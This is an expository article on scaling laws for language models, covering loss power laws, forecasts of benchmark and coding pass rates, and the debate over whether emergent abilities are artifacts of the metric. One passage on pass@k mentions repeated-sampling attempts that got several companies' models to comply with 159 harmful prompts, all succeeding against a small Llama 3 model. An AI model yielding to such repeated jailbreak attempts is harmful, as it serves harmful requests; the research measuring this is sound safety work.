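# Scaling laws for benchmark performance: predicting non-linear scores from smooth ones

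## Training loss, benchmark scores and the gap between them

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's performance to its size, the amount of its training data or the computation used to train it. Developers of large language models use scaling laws to plan large training runs, which usually cost too much to repeat. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to the size they intend to build. This method works well for estimating a model's average error at predicting text. But most people outside a training team want to know how many questions the model will get right on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items. That number can stay flat through several large increases in scale and then climb steeply within one or two more.

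### Loss and training compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a corpus of 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability it assigns to the token that comes next.

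The loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss at that position is ln 2, or 0.69. A probability of one in ten gives 2.30, and a probability of one gives zero, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a perplexity of 10, the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Some papers report the loss as "log-perplexity". The loss is a continuous metric, so a small change in the model's probabilities changes it only slightly. Its absolute value depends on the text and on how the tokenizer splits it, so losses are comparable only when both are the same.

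Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run uses. The usual estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues derived it by counting the operations needed for each token. The model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, which makes 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more, for a total of 6N. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared this estimate with a full count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the estimate.

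### The power law and its floor

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other factors were not the bottleneck. Their exponent for compute was about 0.050, so ten times the compute multiplied the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. A pure power law predicts that the loss will eventually approach zero, which cannot be right for human language because no reader can predict every next word. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the power law in their data but noted that one had to come eventually.

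Later that year Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted a power law plus a constant to models of images, video and mathematics. In terms of compute the formula is

L = E + A/C^α

Here E is the floor, the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Henighan and colleagues interpret it as the randomness of the data. For language, they could not yet meaningfully estimate E, even from the largest models of the time. A/C^α is the loss above the floor, which shrinks as compute grows; A sets its size and α its rate of decline.

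Zhao and Ren (2026) show in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that, for an exponent α, ten times the compute multiplies the loss above the floor by 10^−α, and halving that part of the loss takes 2^(1/α) times the compute. With α = 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies it by 0.79, and halving it takes 1,024 times the compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula for loss with separate terms for model size N and data D, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. They estimated the floor, E, at 1.69, with A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. If a developer always splits the compute budget between N and D in the best way, the formula reduces to a power law in compute alone. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives its exponent as αβ/(α + β), which is about 0.15 for these values.

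The formula also implied that the large models of 2022 had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The fitted formula gives losses of about 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla did perform better, with a perplexity of 7.16 on the Wikitext-103 text collection against Gopher's 7.75. Hoffmann and colleagues urge some caution about this comparison because Chinchilla's training data, being four times as large, is more likely to include the test passages. They also had only these two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales.

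### Fitting on small runs, testing on large ones

Subtracting the floor E from both sides and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − α log C. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −α, which is why scaling plots look so orderly. The line is straight only if E is right, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that an error in the floor distorts the estimate of the exponent. Researchers therefore estimate E, A and α together, searching for the values that best fit the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues ran the search from a grid of starting points and kept the best result. They also used a penalty that grows more slowly for large misses, so that a few odd runs would have less effect on the fit. When they loosened the penalty setting, the curve followed the low-compute runs too closely and predicted the high-compute runs badly.

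A formula's close fit to existing runs is weak evidence that it will predict larger ones, because quite different curves can pass near the same points. A better test is to hold back the largest runs, fit the formula to the smaller ones and compare its predictions with the measured losses. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) did this with a large collection of language-model runs. They sorted the runs into 14 groups by the ratio of training tokens to parameters, held back the eight with the most compute in each group and fitted L = E + A/C^α to the rest. The predictions for the 112 held-back runs were off by 0.99% on average, and by 0.77% in the groups near the best ratio. The method has also been used outside language modelling. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a fit to particle-physics models trained with at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP each. The fit predicted the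 losses of five later models to within 1%, and the largest of these used 113 times that much compute.

These results hold when the small runs and the large one use the same data, architecture and optimization method. If any of these changes, the curve can change too. The small runs also need careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues varied the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They could see no usable law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each scale, and only a rough one with 64. They needed 256 to get an accurate one.

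Even a well-tuned fit predicts the next stretch of the curve much better than its end. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law repeatedly to independent samples of 128 runs each. The fits agreed near the data, but their estimates of the floor, the level where the loss flattens, varied widely. Videau and colleagues fitted two formulas to the same runs and got floors of 0.45 and 0.03. None of the runs had come near the floor, so the data could not determine its value. This uncertainty hardly matters for planning a run ten times larger, but it matters a great deal for claims about where scaling ends.

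### From probabilities to marks

Benchmark scores and training loss both derive from the same model probabilities, but most benchmarks give credit for an item only if the output passes a threshold.

The most common benchmark score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how it is calculated on multiple-choice tests. The evaluator takes the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer and records 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 30% therefore gets full credit if every other option is below 30%, while one that gives it 45% gets nothing if another option has 46%.

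Exact match applies the same all-or-nothing rule to answers the model writes itself, which must match the reference answer in full. For programming and mathematics, evaluators often sample many answers to each problem and report the pass rate, the share that are correct. A related score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample is correct independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A pass rate of 20% would then give a pass@10 of 89%, but real samples tend to share mistakes, which makes the true figure lower.

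Each score also has a chance level, the result of random guessing. It is 25% for questions with four options and close to zero for exact match and for written programs. On MMLU, a four-option test of academic subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla, whose fitted loss is about 0.05 lower, scored 67.6%. The loss formula doesn't show how much accuracy changes with loss, so that relationship has to be estimated from models for which both values are known.

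The usual way to describe the exchange is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steepest in the middle:

score = chance + (100% − chance) / (1 + e^(s(x − m)))

In this version, x is the loss above the floor. The midpoint m is the value of x at which the score is halfway between chance and 100%, and the steepness s controls how quickly the score changes around m. The shape suits a score because a score cannot exceed 100% and seldom settles below chance. Forecasters choose this shape, but no theory of the loss requires it. Many forecasts first predict loss from compute, then predict the score from that loss.

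### Five models and one test

Suppose a developer trains five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before. The first model's loss is 1.00 above the floor, and with an exponent of 0.1, the others' losses are 0.79, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.40 above it. All five take a four-option test on which the true relation between loss and score is a steep logistic curve with midpoint 0.50 and steepness 30. The table gives their scores and the scores that two other logistic curves would produce from the same losses.

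| Compute | Loss above the floor | True curve (midpoint 0.50, steepness 30) | Midpoint 0.30, steepness 12 | Midpoint 0.58, steepness 77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.63 | 26.5% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 62% | 31% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 97% | 43% | 100% |

The fourth model's loss is easy to predict from the first three. The loss fell by 0.206 and then by 0.163, so each drop is about 0.79 times the last, and the next should be about 0.13. That puts the fourth model's loss at 0.50, which is correct. The forecaster does not need to know the floor beforehand, because three evenly spaced points determine all three unknowns in the formula. Small measurement errors change the forecast only slightly. If the third loss came out 0.01 too high, the forecast for the fourth would be 0.53 instead of 0.50. The estimate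 of the floor would move much more, by 0.19, a weakness that Lourie and colleagues also found in real fits.

The scores provide no comparable basis for a forecast. The first two are at chance, and the third is 1.5 points above it. On a test of 1,000 items, luck alone moves a guesser's score by about 1.4 points in either direction, so the third model may look no better than guessing. Even if the forecaster knew that the 26.5% was real, it would give only one equation for two unknowns, the curve's midpoint and its slope. A late midpoint with a gentle slope fits it, and so does an early midpoint with a very steep one, as the last two columns show. The three curves agree to within about a fifth of a point on each of the first three models, but give 31%, 62% and nearly 100% for the fourth. In principle, the second model's score could distinguish the gentle curve, which puts it at 25.2%, from the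 true one, which puts it at 25.0%, but detecting that difference reliably would require a test of some 200,000 items.

More small models would not help much if they all lay on the flat part of the curve. They would make the loss forecast more precise but leave the curve's midpoint and steepness as uncertain as before. Estimating those two parameters takes models that score clearly above chance.

Knowing the curve would not remove the difficulty either. With Hoffmann and colleagues' floor of 1.69, the fourth model's total loss is 2.19. An error of 1%, about the average in Videau and colleagues' tests, is then 0.022. That is very accurate for a loss forecast, but the fourth model sits almost exactly at the curve's midpoint, where it is steepest, so the error moves the predicted score from 62% to either 50% or 74%. The same error would not change the first model's predicted score.

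The example simplifies by assuming that a single fixed curve connects loss to score for every model. This may not hold for real benchmarks, and researchers still dispute how much of a sudden rise in score comes from the model and how much from the scoring method. Under what conditions, then, does a fit on the smooth quantity also predict the score?

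## OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding pass rate

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the first well-known attempt to answer that question for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded forecasts of how often it would write a working program, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's final loss, to check that its training methods behaved alike at small and large scale, as they were designed to. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained in the same way with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI measured loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the fitted curve.

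### A power law for the log pass rate

The coding forecast used HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each problem describes a function, and a program passes only if it satisfies all of the problem's unit tests, which are small automatic checks of its output. If p is a model's pass rate on one problem and C is training compute, OpenAI's formula is

−average(log p) = A/C^α

The average is over a group of problems, and A and α are constants fitted to the smaller models. The formula has the same form as the loss formula from the previous section but without the floor E, so it implies that enough compute would bring every pass rate to 100%.

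*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect this form. The probability that a model writes a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so the negative log of that probability is the total loss over those tokens. If one correct answer is much more likely than the others, this total is approximately the negative log pass rate. If the loss on every token falls as a power law with the same exponent and no floor, the total does too. Most programming problems have many correct solutions, so the argument makes the law plausible but doesn't prove it.

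Suppose a small model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the exponent is 0.2. Its negative log pass rate is 6.9, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that by 0.63. Over four such increases, the pass rate rises from 0.1% to 1.3%, 6.4%, 18% and then 33%. An evaluator who tried the problem once per model would probably see failures and then a success. Because the negative log pass rate shrinks by the same factor at every step, two accurate measurements are enough to determine both constants.

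Averaging the logarithms instead of the pass rates gives hard problems more weight. Suppose a model has a pass rate of 50% on one problem and 0.1% on another. If a larger model raises the second rate to 1%, the average pass rate only rises from 25.05% to 25.5%, but the average negative log falls from 3.8 to 2.6. Early progress on hard problems therefore shows up in the fit long before it noticeably changes the average pass rate.

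The drawback is that the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single problem that a model never solves makes the average infinite. In a small sample, a pass rate of one in a million is indistinguishable from zero. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model in it solved at least once, given a large number of samples.

### What the forecast covered

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six difficulty buckets according to how well smaller models did on them. It plots only the third easiest bucket, where GPT-4's result lies almost on the predicted line. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other five buckets did almost as well. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted, and OpenAI does not explain why. The lack of a floor may have contributed, since one problem with a faulty test or an ambiguous description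 would hold the average below 100%, and this would matter most where the other pass rates are already high.

The forecast is strong evidence because it came before the result and spanned a thousandfold gap in compute, but it concerned a favourable case. HumanEval answers are short, a machine can grade them, and the chance level is close to zero. The fit also included only problems that the small models could sometimes solve, so the forecast covered abilities that had already begun to appear. OpenAI made no forecast for the 15 problems on which a sudden jump would have been most surprising.

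The forecast is also evidence about only one training method, which the small models shared with GPT-4. OpenAI did not disclose that method or GPT-4's size, data or compute, so nobody outside the company can refit the curve or check whether models trained differently would follow it. Outsiders also have only OpenAI's word that it made the forecasts before it had the results.

The formula also uses the average log pass rate, while the score people usually quote is the ordinary average. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval, against 48.1% for its predecessor GPT-3.5. Calculating such a score from the average log pass rate requires knowing how pass rates vary across problems. For example, two problems with pass rates of 50% each have the same average log as two with 25% and 100%, but the ordinary averages are 50% and 62.5%.

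### Sampling until a success appears

Measuring low pass rates takes many samples. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 10,000 samples have a 37% chance of containing no success, and it takes 30,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. Estimating the rate to within about 10% takes around 100 successes, or a million samples. Rougher estimates are adequate on a log scale, where an error of a factor of two changes the negative log by only 0.7 out of 9.2. Even so, 30,000 samples on each of 149 problems would require generating and testing about 4.5 million programs for every model in the series.

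Hu and colleagues reduce the total number of samples needed by varying how many they draw for each problem. Their method, PassUntil, draws and checks answers one at a time until it finds r correct ones, with r set to 1 or 2. If that takes K samples, the estimated pass rate is r/K. Easy problems need only a few samples. Because the model may never solve some problems, sampling stops after 10,000 attempts for HumanEval and 100,000 for the other tasks. Estimates for individual problems are rough. With r = 1 and a true pass rate of one in 10,000, the average value of 1/K is about nine times the true rate, because rare early successes produce very high estimates.

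To test the law, they trained one series of models on code and another on a mixture of code and text. The models had between 36 million and 2.45 billion parameters and were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. In each series, they fitted the law to the six smaller models and used it to forecast the largest model's performance. Besides HumanEval, they used Date Understanding, a set of questions about dates, and Emoji Movie, in which the model has to name the film that a row of emojis describes.

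They made one version of each forecast by fitting the law to the average pass rate over all the problems. They made another by fitting it to each problem separately and averaging the predictions, because problems improve at very different speeds. Between the smallest model and the one with 1.5 billion parameters, the pass rate on one HumanEval problem rose from 0.4% to 80%, while on another it rose from zero to 0.8%. When a problem was too hard to give enough non-zero pass rates, they estimated its pass rate from the model's loss on a reference answer.

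| Task and training data | Measured pass rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast problem by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

Hu and colleagues highlight the problem-by-problem forecast for the code models, which was off by only 0.05% of the measured rate. The other three forecasts missed by 2.9%, 1.7% and 19%, and on Emoji Movie the simpler fit did better. With 164 problems, an error as small as 0.05% is probably partly luck. The largest model also used only about 2.5 times the compute of the next largest, so the experiment tests the shape of the law at small scale but not a forecast across a compute gap like OpenAI's.

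A small pass rate may not follow the law even when it can be measured. Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks that require following deliberately odd patterns, such as rewriting a date in an unusual format. On five of them, the pass rate rose increasingly faster than the law predicts, so a forecast fitted to the small models would have been too low. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

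Hu and colleagues prove that if a task needs several steps and each step follows the law, the combined curve slows down, because the slowest-improving step comes to limit performance on the whole task. Such tasks therefore would not explain the accelerating curves. The researchers suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one takes over at larger scale. They call their test of this idea superficial. They fitted the accelerating curves after seeing all the results and made no forecast from them.

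### Why repeated sampling follows a power law

Drawing more samples also raises the chance that at least one is correct, which pass@k measures for k attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues found that the negative log of the average pass@k falls as a power law in k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues noted that this is puzzling, because failure on any single problem should fall exponentially, which is much faster. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k. With a pass rate of 50%, the chance that ten attempts all fail is about 0.1%.

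Their explanation is that benchmarks contain problems with a wide spread of pass rates. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all k attempts fail is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% for ten attempts and 1% for a hundred. After k attempts, most of the unsolved problems have a pass rate below roughly 1/k, so how quickly the average improves depends on how many problems have pass rates that low. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems with pass rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, the negative log of the average pass@k eventually falls as k^(−b). The converse also holds under mild conditions.

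They checked this on Pythia, a family of openly released models, using 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They also used data on repeated attempts to make several companies' models comply with 159 harmful prompts. In both cases, the curves for individual items were exponential, while the averages mostly followed power laws. The exception was a small Llama 3 model, whose average fell faster than any power law. Every harmful prompt succeeded against it within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very hard items to slow the average's fall.

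This suggests a way to forecast from fewer samples, which can also use the problems that OpenAI's formula had to leave out. If a model fails a problem in all 1,000 samples, the logarithm of its measured pass rate is undefined, but its true pass rate is probably below about 0.1%. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution of pass rates to all the problems, including the count of unsolved ones, and calculate pass@k from it. On simulated data, this method estimated the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the error of a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes. The straight-line fit would have needed 100 to 10,000 times as many samples to be as accurate.

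Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found faults in both methods. The straight-line fit treats pass@1, pass@2 and so on as separate measurements although they all come from the same samples, and the power law may not yet hold at small k. The distribution fit sorts estimated pass rates into bins, which biases the result towards low values. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta-binomial distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem, and draw more of their samples on the hardest problems. Their forecasts were as good as or better than the earlier ones for every model and sampling budget they tried, though on real data they could not easily tell how much the sampling strategy contributed.

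All these forecasts depend on the assumed shape of the distribution of success rates near zero, where there are no observations. Kazdan and colleagues assume that a model has some chance of solving every problem. If a tenth of the problems are impossible for the model, its pass@k will level off at 90%, and a modest number of samples may not reveal this. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) also stress that the power law holds only if success rates have a particular distribution. They need fewer samples because they estimate each question's difficulty from other models' answers, but they call their evidence on repeated sampling preliminary.

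### From repeated attempts back to training compute

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, returned to OpenAI's question with public models. They used Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, including partly trained versions, on 128 problems from MATH and 128 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They took the log of the average pass rate, where OpenAI had taken the average of the logs. This tolerates unsolved problems, at the price of giving the hard ones little weight. They also restored the floor:

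−log(average pass@k) = E + A/C^α

All three constants depend on k. On GSM8K, the exponent rose from about 0.12 with one attempt to about 0.38 with 10,000, and the floor fell from about 2 to zero. A floor of 2 for a single attempt would mean that no amount of compute could raise the pass rate above e^(−2), or 14%. GPT-4 scored 92% on the same benchmark, though its training data included part of GSM8K's training set. The fitted floor applies at most to models trained the way Pythia was, and is little evidence of what language models in general can reach.

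Schaeffer and colleagues tested how far ahead the law could forecast by fitting it to progressively larger sets of models and predicting the performance of the largest model, trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On GSM8K, the forecasts became reliable only once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute, or a factor of about 30 when forecasting for 10,000 attempts. Even then, the error for one attempt was around 10% of the negative log pass rate, so a true pass rate of 5% would be forecast as about 3.7% or 6.7%.

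OpenAI's forecast spanned a thousandfold gap in compute, ten times the limit of about 100 that Schaeffer and colleagues found. Some of the difference may be because OpenAI selected the problems, grouped them by difficulty, and trained a series of models specifically for the forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues used one family of models, so their limit may not apply to others.

They also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability that a model assigns to a worked reference solution. On GSM8K, the fitted constants hardly changed even when the fit used only models with about 1/100,000 of the target model's compute. On MATH, the exponent was stable over only about a hundredfold range of compute. The final forecasts were about as accurate as those made from compute, but to use this method before training a model, a forecaster would first have to predict the probability that the model will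 assign to the reference solution.

### Hints and later forecasts

A newer method avoids the search for rare successes by making the problems easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give a model an adjustable amount of help, for example by showing it the first part of a worked solution. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that score near zero without it. They fit one S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from both compute and help, then set help to zero to get the forecast.

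For their best GSM8K forecast, a second model that could see the solution influenced each token the tested model wrote. They used models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP to forecast the score of one trained with 10^23 FLOP, a gap in compute as wide as OpenAI's. The small models scored 0.5% to 2% unaided. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the large model's actual score of 25.9%, while a standard fit to the small models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low.

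The error depended on how many training runs there were for each model size. Averaged over nine choices of which models to fit, it was 3.3 points when most sizes had several runs and 10.2 points when each had only one. The method also requires worked solutions, and this version needs a capable helper model that divides text into the same tokens. The large model already existed, so this was a test on held-back data, whereas OpenAI had recorded its forecast in advance.

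In 2023 OpenAI said that it planned to register forecasts of various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped that this would become a common goal in the field. Other developers have since published somewhat similar forecasts. Meta forecast Llama 3's multiple-choice scores via the loss on the correct answer. The developers of Delphi, the series of models in the hinting experiment, forecast the accuracy of its largest model with a loss-to-accuracy curve. They fitted the curve to other developers' models because, according to van Adrichem and colleagues, the whole Delphi series scored at chance.

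In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) fitted a power law to the negative log of the overall HumanEval pass rate, and extended it to pass@k. For held-back models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest in the fit, their HumanEval forecasts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, or about 5% of the score. On the coding benchmark LBPP, the average error was 13% of the score. Like OpenAI, they excluded near-zero results from the fit, keeping only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance.

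## Sudden jumps in arithmetic and the choice of metric

OpenAI's coding forecast left out any problem that one of its smaller models never solved. The year before, several groups had described similar tasks, on which language models scored near zero, or no better than guessing, over a wide range of sizes and then improved abruptly. Much of the argument about these jumps concerns arithmetic, because the answers are short and easy to check digit by digit.

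### Scores that stay flat and then rise

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives exact-match scores on 2,000 random problems of each type. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit additions. The next largest, with 13 billion, got about half of the two-digit sums right and less than 10% of anything harder. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues in which accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

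*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability, which is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Many of its examples come from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks that Srivastava and colleagues published the same year. On the BIG-bench arithmetic task, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10^23. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

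According to Berti and colleagues, the BIG-bench researchers found that the abrupt rises disappeared under smoother scores that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues found that, on six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell even among models whose scores had not yet risen. But when they rescored three written-answer tasks using every metric BIG-bench provides, including several that give partial credit, they still saw jumps. They concluded that all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps.

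### How exact match bends a smooth curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the observation about scoring into a simple mathematical model. If a model gives the right token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, so p = e^(−loss). Suppose an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then

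exact match = p^L

and the average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For a ten-token answer, the formulas give:

| Chance that each token is right | Exact match | Natural log of exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | −6.9 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | −3.6 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 11% | −2.2 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | −1.1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | −0.1 | 0.1 |

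Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability. Raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two errors from the average answer, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. The exact-match score rises by less than 3 points in the first case and by 32 points in the second.

The logarithm of the score has no such bend, because log(exact match) = L log p, which is −L times the loss per token. If that loss falls as A/C^α, then

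−log(exact match) = LA/C^α

OpenAI's law for coding pass rates has this form, and Hu and colleagues argue for it using the same reasoning.

Under this law, a longer answer delays the rise without making it steeper on a logarithmic compute axis. Making the answer ten times longer has the same effect as making the loss ten times larger, and with an exponent of 0.3 it takes about 2,200 times the compute to offset that. If the smallest model has p = 0.5, scores on one-token answers start at 50%, so their curve shows only the later part of the rise. The curve for ten-token answers also includes the long flat stretch before it, which makes the ability seem to appear suddenly.

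### What a small test cannot measure

A score on a test of n items cannot fall between zero and 1/n. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a limit of resolution and consider it a second cause of apparent jumps. A model with per-token accuracy p = 0.5 gets about one ten-token answer in 1,000 right, so it would score zero on a test of 100 problems 91% of the time. A model with p = 0.3 would succeed about once in 170,000 problems and would almost always score zero even on a test of 2,000. The two models would probably look equally incapable on the smaller test. On the larger one, the first model would usually score higher, but only by a few correct answers.

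Counting correct tokens extracts much more information from the same outputs. A hundred answers contain 1,000 tokens, enough to estimate p to within a few percentage points and easily distinguish 0.5 from 0.3. Some published jumps come from very small tests. One of the six tasks Wei and colleagues analysed, on logical arguments, has only 32 items, so a single answer changes the score by about 3 percentage points.

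### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation's predictions on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to the public in March 2023, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They had each model multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. For the longer answers, exact match showed the familiar jump. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to get the right answer. On this measure the improvement looked gradual.

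They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model did better than chance on both tasks. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

Rescoring fixed outputs is a clean comparison because only the metric changes. But four models are very few for a claim about the shape of a curve. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and the data would not show a sharp bend between them. Berti and colleagues also object that the plots with extra test data use a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from below 10% to almost 100% looks mild. The logarithmic axis is a fair choice for testing this explanation, which predicts that the log of the score changes smoothly. They also point out that the paper says the data "qualitatively" match the model but gives no error bounds or statistical test of the fit, and this objection is harder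 to answer.

### Which BIG-bench metrics show jumps

Other developers' models were not open to the public, so Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published BIG-bench results for them. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the cases in Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways, and that the jumps do not appear under the other metrics. The 92% share would mean little if nearly all tasks used only those two metrics. Multiple-choice accuracy also has problems of its own, which a later section covers.

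They also found that the jumps in LaMDA's accuracy on some multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gives the right option.

The number of metrics that show jumps depends on how a jump is defined. The analysis used an emergence score, which divides the difference between the best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. Berti and colleagues say the cutoff was 100 and consider it too strict. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump.

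The analysis does weaken one part of Wei and colleagues' case. They still saw jumps under partial-credit metrics, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare runs of words in the output with a reference text. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both metrics change sharply when the error rate per token changes only slightly. The standard version of BLEU, for example, gives zero to an output that shares no run of four words with the reference. Partial credit does not guarantee a smooth curve, so a jump under BLEU is weak evidence of a jump in the model's ability. Later experiments with better continuous metrics, covered in the next section, provide stronger evidence that some jumps are real.

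Some of the reported jumps may also be due to chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, so searching all the combinations would probably turn up some that look abrupt by luck. The paper estimates about a million combinations, but its own figures multiply to only about 88,000, and most tasks do not use every metric.

### Making jumps in image models

Schaeffer and colleagues produced a sudden jump in image models, where nobody had reported one, by changing the metric. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and found that the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then scored each network by the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, this score stayed near zero for the smaller networks and then rose sharply.

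Networks that classify handwritten characters also appear to improve suddenly when they get credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that the metric alone can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but they cannot show that this happened in any particular language task.

Schaeffer and colleagues weakened the paper's claim between versions. In the May 2023 preprint, they wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, they wrote "possibly responsible for some" and acknowledged that some abilities may really appear abruptly, for example because the power law itself changes at a certain scale.

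### Errors that depend on one another

The formula p^L assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues say is untrue. Suppose a model gets 90% of tokens right on ten-token answers. If its errors are independent, about 35% of its answers are fully correct. If its errors all fall in a tenth of the answers, and every token in those answers is wrong, 90% are fully correct. If every answer contains exactly one error, none are fully correct. Token accuracy is 90% in all three cases, so a forecaster who predicted it perfectly could still be badly wrong about exact match.

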